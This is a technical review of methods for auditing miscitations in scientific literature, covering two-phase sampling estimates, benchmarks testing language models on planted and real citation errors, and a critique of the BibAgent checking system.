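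An audit of miscitations could work in four steps:

1. Extract the references and citing sentences, from source files where possible, and report extraction failures separately.
2. Run the checker on every citation.
3. Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged citations, mix them, and have raters judge them without seeing the checker's verdicts.
4. Weight the error rate in each sample by the size of the group it came from.

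Suppose the audit covers 100,000 citations and the checker flags 13,500 of them. Checking all 100,000 would cost about $1,100 at the 1.1 cents per citation that He and colleagues estimated for their own check. Raters then check 900 citations by hand, about four times as many as in a typical medical audit.

| Group | Citations | Checked by hand | Miscitations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
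| Flagged | 13,500 | 300 | 200 (66.7%) | 9,000 |
| Not flagged | 86,500 | 600 | 7 (1.2%) | about 1,010 |

The estimated prevalence is 10,010 / 100,000, or 10.0%. Its variance adds up the uncertainty in the two samples, with the square of each group's share of all citations as its weight:

0.135² × (0.667 × 0.333 / 300) + 0.865² × (0.0117 × 0.9883 / 600) ≈ 0.000028

The square root of the variance gives a standard error of 0.53 percentage points and a 95% interval of 9.0% to 11.0%. This calculation is rough because one sample contains only seven errors. A version based on the Wilson interval, which handles small counts better, gives 9.1% to 11.3%.

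With 900 randomly chosen citations and no checker, the margin would be about 2.0 points either way, and matching the two-phase audit's margin would take about 3,200 hand checks. Using those 900 citations to measure recall and specificity for Rogan and Gladen's formula would give a margin of about 1.7 points. Weighting the error rates among the flagged and unflagged citations in the same sample would reduce it to 1.3. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also finds that methods like this weighting are more precise. Rogan and Gladen's formula is less precise because it uses the hand-checked sample only to measure the checker, and not the number of errors found in that sample. The rest of the two-phase audit's improvement comes from checking a larger share of the flagged citations.

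Pooling the two samples would overstate both prevalence and recall, because the auditor deliberately checked a larger share of the flagged citations than of the unflagged ones. Prevalence would come out at 23% (207 miscitations among 900 checked citations) and recall at 97% (200 of those 207 were flagged). With the correct weights, recall is 9,000 / 10,010, or 90%.

Some audits check only the flags. In the example, this would give an estimate of 9.0% and leave about 1,000 miscitations uncounted. If the checker's recall were only 45%, the same 9,000 correct flags would mean 20,000 miscitations. The flagged share and the precision would be the same, so checking the flags could not distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 20%. *HalluCitation Matters* accepts this limitation for fabricated references. It checked only the program's candidates by hand, choosing to miss some errors in order to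 avoid false accusations.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of references generated by language models, did recheck unflagged items. Its sample contained 75 references from each of three groups that its program had classified as confirmed, probable matches and hallucinated. All 75 confirmed references were real, but so were 8 of the 75 classified as hallucinated. Another language model with web search made these judgments, and the error rate of this recheck is unknown. Even if every judgment was right, finding no errors in 75 confirmed references can't rule out an error rate of nearly 5% among all the references the program confirmed.

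The interval in the worked example also assumes that the raters are right and that errors are spread evenly across papers. More hand checks won't help if the raters are consistently too strict. Uneven errors are easier to deal with. In İlter's re-audit, four surveys contained 21 of the 41 real works cited with a faulty identifier, and miscitations may cluster in the same way. Auditors can allow for clustering by calculating the interval with whole papers as the units instead of single citations, which will usually widen it.

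Rare errors are hard to count even with this design. At a prevalence of 1%, only about 0.1% of the unflagged citations would be miscitations, and a sample of 600 would more likely than not contain none. Even if it did contain none, the checker could have missed almost 600 miscitations in the full set, compared with the 900 it flagged. Auditors would need to check thousands of unflagged citations to get a more precise estimate. If miscitations are anywhere near as common in machine learning as in medicine, a few hundred should be enough.

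## Language models tested on planted and on real miscitations

An audit that screens every citation by machine is only as good as its support checker, and a large language model is the obvious candidate for that role. Researchers have tested these models on planted errors, made by altering correct citations, and on real errors made by authors. Recent models do very well on the largest set of planted errors from machine learning. They do much worse on real errors, and they also flag many citations that experts accept.

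### Making errors on purpose

*How Are Citations Wrong?* by Liu and colleagues introduces VeriCite, a dataset of 1,453 citations, mostly from machine learning. Each entry has a citing sentence, an evidence passage and a label. Of the citations, 504 are correct and 949 contain an error from one of nine categories.

| Category | Citations | What the source reports | What the citing sentence claims |
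|---|---|---|---|
| No Evidence | 431 | How male moths respond to pheromones | Organic materials are useful in electronics |
| Entity Error | 116 | The researchers used DeepSeek | The researchers used ChatGPT |
| Opposite | 92 | A treatment affected symptoms | The treatment had no effect |
| Numeric Error | 85 | 30% of participants had side effects | 50% had side effects |
| Over-Generalization | 74 | A difficulty with analysing Twitter posts | The same difficulty for all social media |
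| Over-Specific | 61 | Several variables, including age and income | Only some of those variables |
| Tortured Phrase | 47 | "Machine learning" | "Device learning" |
| Partial Evidence | 25 | A link between body weight and heart disease | A link with heart disease and cancer |
| Other | 18 | | Any error that fits no other category |

The moth example is real. Thousands of unrelated studies appear to cite that paper because of a fault in the system that resolves DOIs.

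Liu and colleagues took part of their data from *SciCiteVal* (2026), an earlier dataset by the same group that paired correct and distorted citing sentences with evidence passages. Two language-processing researchers therefore only had to sort the distorted sentences into categories and explain each error.

The rest of VeriCite comes from QASPER, a collection of questions about language-processing papers, with answers and the passages that support them. For example, the question might be which languages a dataset covers, and the answer might be English and German. An annotator first wrote a correct citing sentence from the answer, "The dataset covers English and German [1]." The annotator then distorted it, perhaps by changing German to French, smoothed the wording, and wrote down what was wrong. None of the sentences in this part of VeriCite, including the correct ones, comes from a published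 paper.

Liu and colleagues also looked for a real example of every category except "Other", but not all of the examples fit well. One source had counted the focus groups in published studies and found anything from 1 to 96. Another paper cited it as recommending a particular number, although it recommended none. Liu and colleagues file this miscitation under Over-Specific, but the main problem is that the citing authors mistook a description for advice, and none of the nine categories covers that. The source's authors later found similar misreadings in about half of 205 articles that cited it.

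To check the labels, two annotators independently categorised some of the distorted citations. Cohen's kappa was 0.763 on 15 citations from *SciCiteVal* and 0.634 on 49 from QASPER. Both values are good, but the samples are so small that one more disagreement on *SciCiteVal* would have lowered its kappa to about 0.68. The annotators also worked only on distorted citations, so their agreement doesn't measure how consistently they would notice an error.

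### Finding the error and naming it

Liu and colleagues gave eight models the citing sentence, the evidence passage and the category definitions, and asked for one of ten labels. They then merged the nine error labels to measure how often the models could at least distinguish correct citations from incorrect ones. The table gives macro-F1 scores in thinking mode, where the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

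| Model | Correct or incorrect | All ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 (397B) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Seven of the models could also answer without thinking. Thinking raised their scores by an average of 0.13 on the ten labels, but by only 0.01 on telling correct citations from incorrect ones. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did slightly worse on the ten labels with thinking.

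The scores in the middle column are probably too high. Merging the error labels can't change the F1 for the label "Correct", and Liu and colleagues report only 0.78 to 0.86 for it. Given 504 correct and 949 incorrect citations, the macro-F1 on two labels should be roughly 0.80 to 0.90 rather than the reported 0.92 to 0.97. Both sets of scores supposedly come from the same predictions, so at least one must contain a mistake. A macro-F1 of 0.80 to 0.90 would still be a good result.

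The scores in the last column understate the models' performance because they include the F1 for "Other", which has 18 examples and which almost no model ever got right. Leaving it out would raise the average from 0.54 to 0.59. The models chose the exact label for about three quarters of the citations.

### Broad claims, partial support and silent repairs

The models' scores vary widely between categories.

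| Label | Best model's F1 | Worst model's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No Evidence | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Numeric Error | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Correct | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Tortured Phrase | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Opposite | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Entity Error | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Over-Generalization | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Over-Specific | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Partial Evidence | 0.43 | 0.19 |

A model can often spot a wrong number by comparing it with the one in the cited paper. Recognising an overgeneralization requires judging how far a finding extends, because authors routinely restate findings in broader terms without misleading anyone.

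The categories also overlap. Liu and colleagues define an error as Over-Generalization if the evidence passage directly shows that the claim is too broad, and as Partial Evidence if the passage leaves the unsupported part open. But a passage about Twitter also leaves open whether other social media have the same difficulty, so a model could reasonably choose either label. Confusing the two matters little to an author checking a draft, because either label leads to the same faulty sentence. Partial Evidence also has only 25 examples, so a few verdicts can change its score a lot.

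Accepting the sentence as correct is worse, and the models sometimes did so after identifying the error. One citing sentence contained "device learning" instead of "machine learning". Qwen-3.6-Plus identified the intended term, called the error "a minor typo" and accepted the citation. Another citing sentence gave the source 300 more annotations than an earlier dataset, when the counts were 1,593 and 1,315. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated the difference as 278 but accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation".

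Language models learn from text full of typos and loose wording, and it is usually helpful to overlook them. The prompt may also have encouraged this, since it began by asking whether the evidence justifies the claim, and the answer is yes once a model has worked out the intended meaning. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.82 on tortured phrases, so models can avoid overlooking such wording.

A medical auditor would probably accept "300 more" as rounding, and "device learning" is bad English but does not misrepresent the source. Some of VeriCite's planted errors therefore count as errors only under its own strict rules.

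On other citations, a model was stricter than the annotators. One source described a training set for a program that recognises what users want. The annotators accepted a citing sentence that mentioned "user questions", since such a program must work on them. GPT-6.1 Sol marked it as an error on the grounds that the source passage never mentions questions. Five of the eight models found an error in this citation.

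### Real errors in biomedical papers

The 3,063 citations that Sarol and colleagues labelled in 2024 are still the largest public set of real errors with full-text evidence. They chose 100 highly cited biomedical papers on a range of diseases, then randomly selected articles that cited one of them more than once. The sample therefore over-represents famous sources and authors who relied on them repeatedly.

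Five life sciences students labelled the citations. All five worked on the first 10 papers, pairs worked on the next 20, and single students worked on the remaining 70, with a second student reviewing each one's work. They found errors in 39.2% of the citations, which the table breaks down.

| Label | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,863 | 60.8% |
| Contradicts the source | 92 | 3.0% |
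| On topic, but not fully substantiated | 243 | 7.9% |
| Irrelevant source | 217 | 7.1% |
| Misquoted number | 38 | 1.2% |
| Oversimplified | 111 | 3.6% |
| Indirect (the source cites someone else for it) | 82 | 2.7% |
| Unclear what the author took from the source | 417 | 13.6% |

Sarol and colleagues count the three labels after "Accurate" as major errors. The major error rate is 18.0%, more than twice the rate in the pooled medical audits. Students may have missed support that a specialist would have recognised, and the unusual sample could also explain part of the difference.

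The models had to label each citation accurate, not accurate or irrelevant. Sarol and colleagues counted indirect citations as accurate and unclear ones as not accurate. Unclear citations make up 417 of the 901 labeled not accurate. A model that labels one of these accurate is marked wrong, even though the source may well support the claim.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Sarol and colleagues tested GPT-4 in February 2024 and found an F1 of 0.80 for accurate citations, 0.48 for irrelevant ones and 0.09 for inaccurate ones. It chose the right label 65% of the time, hardly better than labelling every citation accurate, which would be right for about 63% of the full dataset. MultiVerS, a smaller model that they trained on part of the data, did better on inaccurate citations (F1 0.43) but chose the right label only 59% of the time.

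These models relied on a search program to pick sentences from the source, and the program's top 20 sentences included only about half of those the annotators had marked. When MultiVerS received the annotators' evidence sentences instead, its macro-F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.75.

Much of that gain may be artificial. The annotators marked no evidence for irrelevant or unclear citations, so a model could have recognized these citations by their empty passages. The F1 for irrelevant citations rose from 0.42 to 0.93, while the F1 for inaccurate ones rose only from 0.43 to 0.52.

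### Newer models on real errors

Mocan and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on 100 citations from Sarol's data. The model was 72% to 73% accurate when given the annotated evidence and 59% to 64% accurate when given the three best passages from a search.

That accuracy depends on a generous scoring rule. Their program has a label that Sarol's data lack, "partially supported", which they counted as "supported" to get 72%. When they counted it as "not enough information" instead, accuracy fell to 32%. Only the treatment of this label changed, so at least 40% of all the citations were ones the annotators had accepted but the model labeled "partially supported". If accurate citations were as common in the test as in the full dataset, the model gave that label to more than six in ten of them.

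A user therefore has to either ignore "partially supported" verdicts and miss many subtle errors, or read a long list of warnings about sound citations. Reviewers who tried the program also complained that it often gave this verdict because of minor differences in terminology. One reviewer would have accepted about a third of the citations marked "partially supported".

Older models had a similar tendency. In *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, Zhang and Abernethy (2024) tested three GPT models on 250 real citations, of which 112 were unsubstantiated, 14 partially substantiated and 124 fully substantiated. They took 163 from earlier audits and other published examples, 80 from comments on PubPeer, a site where researchers criticise published papers, and 7 from journmals' corrections.

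GPT-4 Turbo did best when it received the source's title, abstract and three excerpts. It correctly labelled 84% of the unsubstantiated citations and 63% of the fully substantiated ones. If 8% of citations had errors of this kind, the model would wrongly flag four or five citations for every one it flagged correctly. With only the title and abstract, GPT-4o correctly labelled 92% of the unsubstantiated citations but only 14% of the substantiated ones.

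Most of its other verdicts on good citations were "partially substantiated". In a similar case, GPT-4 Turbo flagged a sentence about metal catalysts "such as copper" because the cited paper used palladium. The human label was "fully substantiated", since copper was only an example.

Many of the errors in this dataset were also blatant. One paper on translation classes in high schools cited a study of how cells translate genes into proteins. GPT-4o caught 90% of the unsubstantiated citations from the title alone, so detecting most of them didn't require careful reading.

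Some real errors are so obvious that a simple comparison of wording finds them. *Miscitations in Scientific Papers* (Liu, Barhoumi and Labbé, 2024) collected 199 real citations, 99 of which cited a paper from a completely different field. A program that measured how similar each citing sentence was to the source's abstract sorted 93% of the citations correctly.

The most striking drop in performance from constructed to real citations comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*. They tested the same models on SciFact, a benchmark of short scientific claims that annotators had written from citing sentences, and on 222 real citations from an audit of leading science journals. The table shows the F1 for claims that the source contradicts.

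| Model | SciFact claims | Real citations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The comparison is biased against the models because "contradict" has a different meaning in the second test. Huang and colleagues used it for all unsubstantiated and partially substantiated citations, including those whose source doesn't address the claim. In those cases, a model that correctly answered "not enough information" would have been marked wrong. Zhang and Abernethy offered a label that fits such cases and got far better results from older models, although the miscitations they tested were also more blatant.

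The models also received only abstracts. That was enough for SciFact, whose labels are based on abstracts, but the auditors of the real citations had judged them against the full papers. Giving the models more text helped only a little. The best search method raised the F1 for errors to 0.24, and Qwen-Plus scored 0.11 with the complete papers, lower than with a selection of sentences.

### Errors planted in whole papers

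In the tests described so far, the model was given the citation to judge. Two studies from November 2026 instead planted errors in complete papers, where a checker also has to find the faulty citation.

*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 AI agents that writes a paper from research data. One agent compares each citing sentence with the abstract of the cited work. To test this agent, Nguyen and Bagci swapped references in a finished paper so that five citations pointed to the wrong source. For example, a sentence about robust loss functions now cited a paper on loss correction, a different technique. The agent found all five errors in each of three runs and flagged none of the six control citations.

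Five errors and six correct citations are too few to establish much. A checker that finds only 55% of such errors would still find all five about one time in twenty, and one that wrongly flags 39% of correct citations would pass all six about as often. Repeating the test on the same sentences adds little evidence. The controls were also easy, because the system had already approved those sentences when it wrote the paper.

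The agent found two real miscitations in a paper written by an earlier version of the system. One sentence described MentorNet as a method that selects training examples with a small loss, but it learns how to weight examples. Two people checked 82 citing sentences in five AI-written papers and found one that its source only partly supported. The more common error was claiming more than the papers' own experiments had tested.

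Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a larger test. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, and asked twelve AI reviewers for a report on each altered copy. Ninety of the errors were miscitations, 45 in each field, at three levels of severity:

- **Subtle:** a cited value of 14.3% became 16.5%, about one standard error higher.
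- **Clear:** a result that held "for several leptonic channels" lost that restriction.
- **Blatant:** an upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays became a lower limit.

The table shows the share of planted miscitations that some of the reviewers found.

| Reviewer | Machine learning | Astrophysics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 13% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 58% | 21% |
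| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 29% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 58% | 18% |
| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 60% | 27% |
| Skepthical | 53% | 47% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 9 to 14 points.

Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, always downloads the cited papers it checks. Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 in this test, could have done so but never did. Reading the cited papers made a large difference in astrophysics and none in machine learning, where models seem able to catch many errors from their training alone. The researchers judged that general knowledge of the field was enough to catch 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics.

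This suggests that memory would help less with new or obscure machine learning papers. Skepthical checks at most 13 statements per paper to limit costs, so it probably never checked some of the planted errors.

The reviewers seemed to raise few false alarms. On copies without planted errors, a panel of language models judged 4.0% of Skepthical's 99 flags in machine learning to be clearly false, and 11.5% to 22.7% of the flags from single models with detailed instructions. These are shares of all flags, including those about mathematics and writing, so they don't show how many correct citations a reviewer would flag, which an auditor needs to know.

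### Why the scores differ

At least three things could explain why models do so much better on VeriCite than on Sarol's data: VeriCite gives them the evidence passage, its planted errors are easier to spot, and people disagree about the real errors in Sarol's data.

The passage the model is given accounts for part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Terra did 9 to 13 points better with the annotated evidence than with retrieved passages, though this may overstate the effect because an empty passage could have given away some answers, as with MultiVerS. Finding the right passage isn't the only difficulty, since the model reached only 72% on the real citations even with the annotated evidence.

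The two datasets also differ in their mix of errors. The next table matches their categories as closely as possible, leaving out Sarol's indirect and unclear citations, which have no counterpart in VeriCite.

| Kind of error | VeriCite (949 errors) | Sarol and colleagues (701 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| No support, or an irrelevant source | 45% | 31% |
| Support for only part of the claim | 3% | 35% |
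| Too broad, too narrow or oversimplified | 14% | 16% |
| Opposite of the source | 10% | 13% |
| Wrong number | 9% | 5% |
| Wrong name or term | 17% | no such label |
| Other | 2% | no such label |

The match is rough, since some of VeriCite's "No Evidence" citations may have a source on the right topic. But models score at least 0.92 on that category, so most of its examples are probably easy. Incomplete support, the most common kind of real error, is rare in VeriCite and among the hardest for models to recognise. A test set with a realistic mix of errors would probably give lower scores.

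Planted errors aren't always easy to detect, though. Mocan and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Terra on *SciCiteVal*, whose errors are all planted, and it was only 66% accurate, lower than on Sarol's real citations. The generous scoring rule may explain this, because a planted error counts as missed if the model calls the claim partially supported. In VeriCite, which contains some of the same material, any error label counts as a detection. The scoring rule may therefore matter as much as whether the errors are real or planted.

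Disagreement among annotators also limits how well any model can score. Sarol's annotators reached a kappa of 0.31 on the accuracy labels. If they used the eight labels in the same proportions as the finished dataset, two of them would have agreed on about 59% of citations. GPT-5.6 Terra's 72% with three labels is not directly comparable, but some of its supposed mistakes are probably on citations that the annotators would have disagreed about. VeriCite's annotators planted the QASPER errors themselves, so they knew where each one was.

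The existing results can't show how much each cause contributes, because the tests also differ in field, models and labels. A better experiment would start with papers that contain known real errors and plant further errors in their correct citations. Specialists and models would then check all the citations against the full sources, without knowing which ones had been altered. Nobody appears to have done this.

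## BibAgent, a system that checks whole papers

To judge a citation, a language model needs the citing sentence, the cited source and the relevant passage. Researchers who test models usually supply at least some of these. The system in *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete paper and finds all three itself. If a source is behind a paywall, the system infers the source's content from other papers that cite it.

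### From a sentence to a verdict

BibAgent first converts the paper into plain text that keeps the headings, equations and citations. In a LaTeX file, each citation command names its reference, so BibAgent can match citations to references exactly. For a PDF, it has GPT-4o transcribe an image of each page and then repairs sentences that run across a page break. It also checks for signs of a bad transcription, such as a gap in the numbering of equations or citations, and redoes the affected pages. These steps matter because garbled PDF text caused most of the false alarms behind İlter's withdrawn figure. Li and colleagues don't report how often BibAgent's transcriptions contain errors.

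Next, the program looks for each source by its DOI, on publishers' sites and in open repositories. If it finds no convincing match, it labels the reference a "ghost citation" and counts it as an error. This risks mislabeling real sources, because most of the references that *GhostCite*'s program failed to find were real works or web pages.

If the full text is available, BibAgent checks the citation in up to six steps:

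1. It turns the citing sentence and each paragraph of the source into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the 10 paragraphs closest to the sentence.
2. A slower model compares the sentence with each of the 10 and keeps the best 3.
3. An entailment model reads these paragraphs three sentences at a time. For each group of three, it estimates the probability that the group entails the citing sentence and the probability that it contradicts it.
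4. If the highest entailment probability is above 0.9, BibAgent accepts the citation. If the highest contradiction probability is above 0.9, it reports a miscitation.
5. If both are low, or the two conflict, it adds the sentences before and after the citing sentence and repeats the comparison.
6. If the result is still unclear, a large reasoning model answers five times, and the majority decides.

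Suppose the citing sentence is "Deleting repeated documents from the training data makes language models more accurate", but the source tested only one small model. The best match might have an entailment probability of 0.6 and a contradiction probability of 0.05. Neither is above 0.9, so the citation would probably go to the reasoning model. If four of its five answers were "miscitation", the verdict would be "miscitation".

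The entailment model takes little compute, so BibAgent uses the more compute-intensive model only for hard cases. But step 4 can accept a citation based on a single passage, which may not report the source's own finding. If the source's introduction mentions that earlier researchers found a gain in accuracy, BibAgent could accept a citation to the source for that gain, although a medical auditor would call it a secondary quotation.

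Step 5 can also make a correct citation harder to confirm. The neighbouring sentences help when the citing sentence begins with "This method", but they may also contain the citing authors' own statements. If the next sentence is "We therefore removed all duplicates from our corpus", no source could entail the combined text.

### Five kinds of error

When BibAgent reports a miscitation, GPT-4o labels it with the first category that applies from the five listed below.

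| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Attribution and traceability | A source that nobody can find, or the wrong authors |
| Citation validity | A retracted or obsolete source, or a review cited as if it were the original study |
| Content misrepresentation | A claim that distorts, invents or reverses what the source reports |
| Scope extrapolation | A correct finding applied to a population, setting or task that the source didn't cover |
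| Evidence characterization | A correlation presented as a cause, or a weak effect as a definite one |

The invented sentence about repeated documents would be a scope extrapolation. The scheme covers more than strict miscitation, because it includes fabricated references and retracted papers that support the claim. It has no separate category for citing a source on an unrelated topic, one of the more common errors in Sarol and colleagues' data. Those errors probably fit best under content misrepresentation.

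To test the scheme, Li and colleagues had three experts independently label each of 500 miscitations. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.73, which is good for a choice among five labels. The calculation leaves out any case that an expert marked "other" (4.2% of labels) or "uncertain" (3.6%), and those were probably the hardest.

BibAgent can miss citations that belong in its validity category because of the order of its steps. It considers whether a source has been retracted when it chooses a category, but it chooses categories only for citations it has already flagged. An accurate description of a retracted paper's findings would probably pass the entailment check and so not be flagged.

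### Letting other papers describe the source

When a source is paywalled, BibAgent searches OpenAlex for papers that cite it and keeps those whose full text is free. It extracts what each paper says about the source and has a language model sort these claims into groups, such as claims about the method, the data or a particular result. The model then writes one statement for each group, containing only what the claims have in common.

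Each statement's weight depends on the papers behind it. A paper's influence combines two percentiles, one for its citations compared with papers from the same field and year, and one for the standing of its journal or conference:

influence = 0.6 × citation percentile + 0.4 × venue percentile

A paper at the 90th percentile for citations in a venue at the 50th has an influence of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. For preprints, the program multiplies the venue percentile by 0.85. To calculate each statement's weight *γ*, it adds up the influence of the papers behind that statement and divides by the total for all statements, so the weights add up to 1.

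A language model then compares each statement with the citing sentence. The vote *v* is +1 if the statement entails the sentence, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The final score is

*V* = Σ *v* × *γ*

A score above 0.3 means "supported", one below −0.3 means "miscitation", and anything between is "undecidable". BibAgent also gives no verdict if it finds fewer than six citing papers.

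Suppose another author cites the same source for the claim that deleting repeated documents makes language models *less* accurate. Eight open papers describe the source, and their claims form three groups.

| Statement about the source | Total influence | Weight | Vote | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting repeated documents improved accuracy | 3.0 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| It also shortened training | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
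| The authors released a tool for finding duplicates | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The score is −0.6, so BibAgent would correctly report a miscitation. The original sentence, which claims a gain for language models in general, would get +0.6 and count as supported. The eight papers didn't mention that the source tested only one small model, so BibAgent can't detect that the claim is too broad.

The appendix of *BibAgent* adds stricter rules, which would change both verdicts. It calculates a confidence score:

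confidence = |*V*| × min(1, *n* / 6) × (1 − *H*) × *a*

Here *n* is the effective number of statements, 1 / Σ*γ*², which is lower when one statement has most of the weight. *H* measures disagreement, from 0 when all the weight is on one kind of vote to 1 when it is split equally among the three. The last factor, *a*, is the share of repeated comparisons that gave the same answer. BibAgent withholds its verdict if confidence is below 0.5 or *H* is above 0.6.

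In the example, *n* is 2.3 and *H* is 0.61. Even with *a* at its maximum of 1, confidence is only 0.6 × 0.38 × 0.39 = 0.09, so BibAgent would return "undecidable" for both claims.

The formula also lowers confidence when papers agree. If all eight papers made the same claim about the source, there would be only one statement, so *n* would be 1 and confidence at most 0.17. To reach 0.5, a citation needs at least three statements that all support it or all contradict it. This should rarely happen, because the groups are supposed to cover different aspects of the source. Yet BibAgent handled more than half of the paywalled test cases correctly with every model, so the experiments may have used a different formula from the printed one. It would make more sense if *n* counted papers instead of statements, although the example would still be undecidable, with a confidence of 0.23.

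### When most citing papers are wrong

One objection is that BibAgent would confirm an error that many papers have repeated. Letrud and Hernes counted articles that cite a publication debunking a myth, and found that 468 affirmed the myth, 105 were neutral and 40 were critical. These counts allow a realistic test, which assumes that one paywalled source has citing papers in the same proportions, that all of them have equal influence, and that each attributes its own view to the source.

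A new paper that cites the source in support of the myth would score (468 − 40) / 613 = 0.70, so under the basic rule the citation would count as supported. A paper that correctly cites the source as debunking the myth would score −0.70, and BibAgent would report a miscitation.

The rules in the appendix would prevent both mistakes, because confidence would be at most 0.26, below the required 0.5. But if 90% of the papers affirmed the myth and the rest were evenly split between neutral and critical, confidence would be 0.54 (taking *n* as the number of papers), and BibAgent would confirm the myth. The safeguards work when citing papers disagree, but they can fail when most of them repeat the same error, which is what makes a widespread miscitation dangerous.

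Requiring six papers doesn't solve this either. BibAgent treats them as independent evidence, but five may have copied the claim from the sixth, and findings can also change as authors repeat them. Weighting papers by influence could give an error more weight if it began in a famous paper.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reproduce "collective misconceptions" and favour prestigious venues. They recommend that a person review any consequential decision and that nobody impose sanctions based on BibAgent's output alone. The program records each citing paper, statement, weight and vote to make this review possible. These precautions are sensible, but a reviewer who sees forty papers making the same mistaken claim may well believe it.

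A simpler precaution would be to read the source's abstract, which is often free even when the article is not. The abstract of a debunking paper would usually reveal the mistake. The method as described uses only the source's title, authors, venue, year and DOI, and statements about it in other papers.

Paywalls are less of a problem in machine learning than in medicine, since Mocan and colleagues found free full texts for a far larger share of machine learning references.

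### MisciteBench

Li and colleagues tested BibAgent on MisciteBench, a set of 6,350 miscitations written by a language model. To build it, they took the journal with the highest impact factor in each of the 254 subject categories of a standard journal index and looked for its most-cited research article from 2024 or 2025.

They wanted papers that the models didn't already know. For each candidate, they prepared ten questions about details in the full text and gave a panel of language models only the title, authors, venue and year. If any model answered even one question correctly, they rejected the paper and tried the next most-cited one. This is a strength, because Zubeldia and colleagues found that models can catch many planted errors in machine learning papers from memory.

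Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each paper and wrote 25 miscitations of it, five in each of the five categories. Three categories were "surface" errors that a single passage could expose, and two were "deep" errors that were supposed to require an understanding of the whole paper. GPT-5.1 checked the miscitations, and then three or four experts in the field checked them. A miscitation stayed in the set only if all the experts agreed that it was wrong, that the category was right and that the explanation was accurate.

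The experts' review makes the labels more reliable than those in most test sets, but unanimous agreement favours clear errors. Real miscitations are often ambiguous, as the low agreement among Sarol and colleagues' annotators shows. The set also probably contains few of the careless citations that authors make without reading the source, because Gemini wrote each sentence by distorting a paper it had been given.

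### Results in the tables

When the source was available, BibAgent did better with all 23 models than the same model did when it read the whole cited paper in one prompt. In the paywall test, which used only the 3,810 surface errors, BibAgent did better with all 20 models than a model that could search the web. The table shows the percentage of miscitations that counted as correctly diagnosed.

| Model | Whole source in one prompt | BibAgent with the source | Web search | BibAgent without the source |
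|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.3 | 100.0 | 34.4 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.1 | 98.8 | 36.2 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.8 | 97.9 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.0 | 98.6 | 14.8 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 94.8 | 22.1 | 66.5 |
| Ministral 3 (14B) | 56.2 | 82.1 | 17.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 54.8 | 80.2 | 2.1 | 54.2 |

The paper's text doesn't match its tables. The text reports gains of 5.7 to 19.8 points when the source is available, but in the tables they range from 2.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25.9 for Ministral 3, and 7 of the 23 models fall outside the reported range. The text also names GPT-4o as an example of the largest gains, although its gain of 10.2 points is the median. For the paywall test, the text gives BibAgent's lowest score as 36.5 in one place, but the lowest in the table is 54.2.

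These mistakes don't change the main result. The best models had little room to improve, and weak models gained the most, probably because they struggle to find the evidence in a long paper.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached a surprising 100.0% with BibAgent, which means each failed on at most about three of the 6,350 miscitations. Two fifths of the miscitations were deep errors, yet three paragraphs of the source were apparently enough to diagnose nearly all of them. The entailment model must also have given almost no miscitation an entailment probability above 0.9, even though it had no training on miscitations, because BibAgent accepts any citation above that threshold without consulting the reasoning model. Many of the deep errors may be easier than Li and colleagues intended.

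### What counts as a correct answer

Each model answered three times, and a miscitation counted as correctly diagnosed if any answer was right, which raises the scores. If each answer independently had a 60% chance of being right, at least one would be right 94% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but a user who gets three different answers won't know which to believe.

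In another respect the score is strict, because an answer needs both the correct verdict and an explanation that GPT-4o considers equivalent to the one in the test set. People who checked over 3,000 of GPT-4o's decisions disagreed with fewer than 0.5% of them. An answer of "undecidable" counts as a failure, so a cautious refusal lowers the paywall scores as much as a wrong answer does.

The biggest limitation is that MisciteBench contains no correct citations. A program that called every citation a miscitation would get every verdict right and fail only when its explanation was wrong. The scores therefore don't measure specificity, which matters because when miscitations are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate makes most flags wrong.

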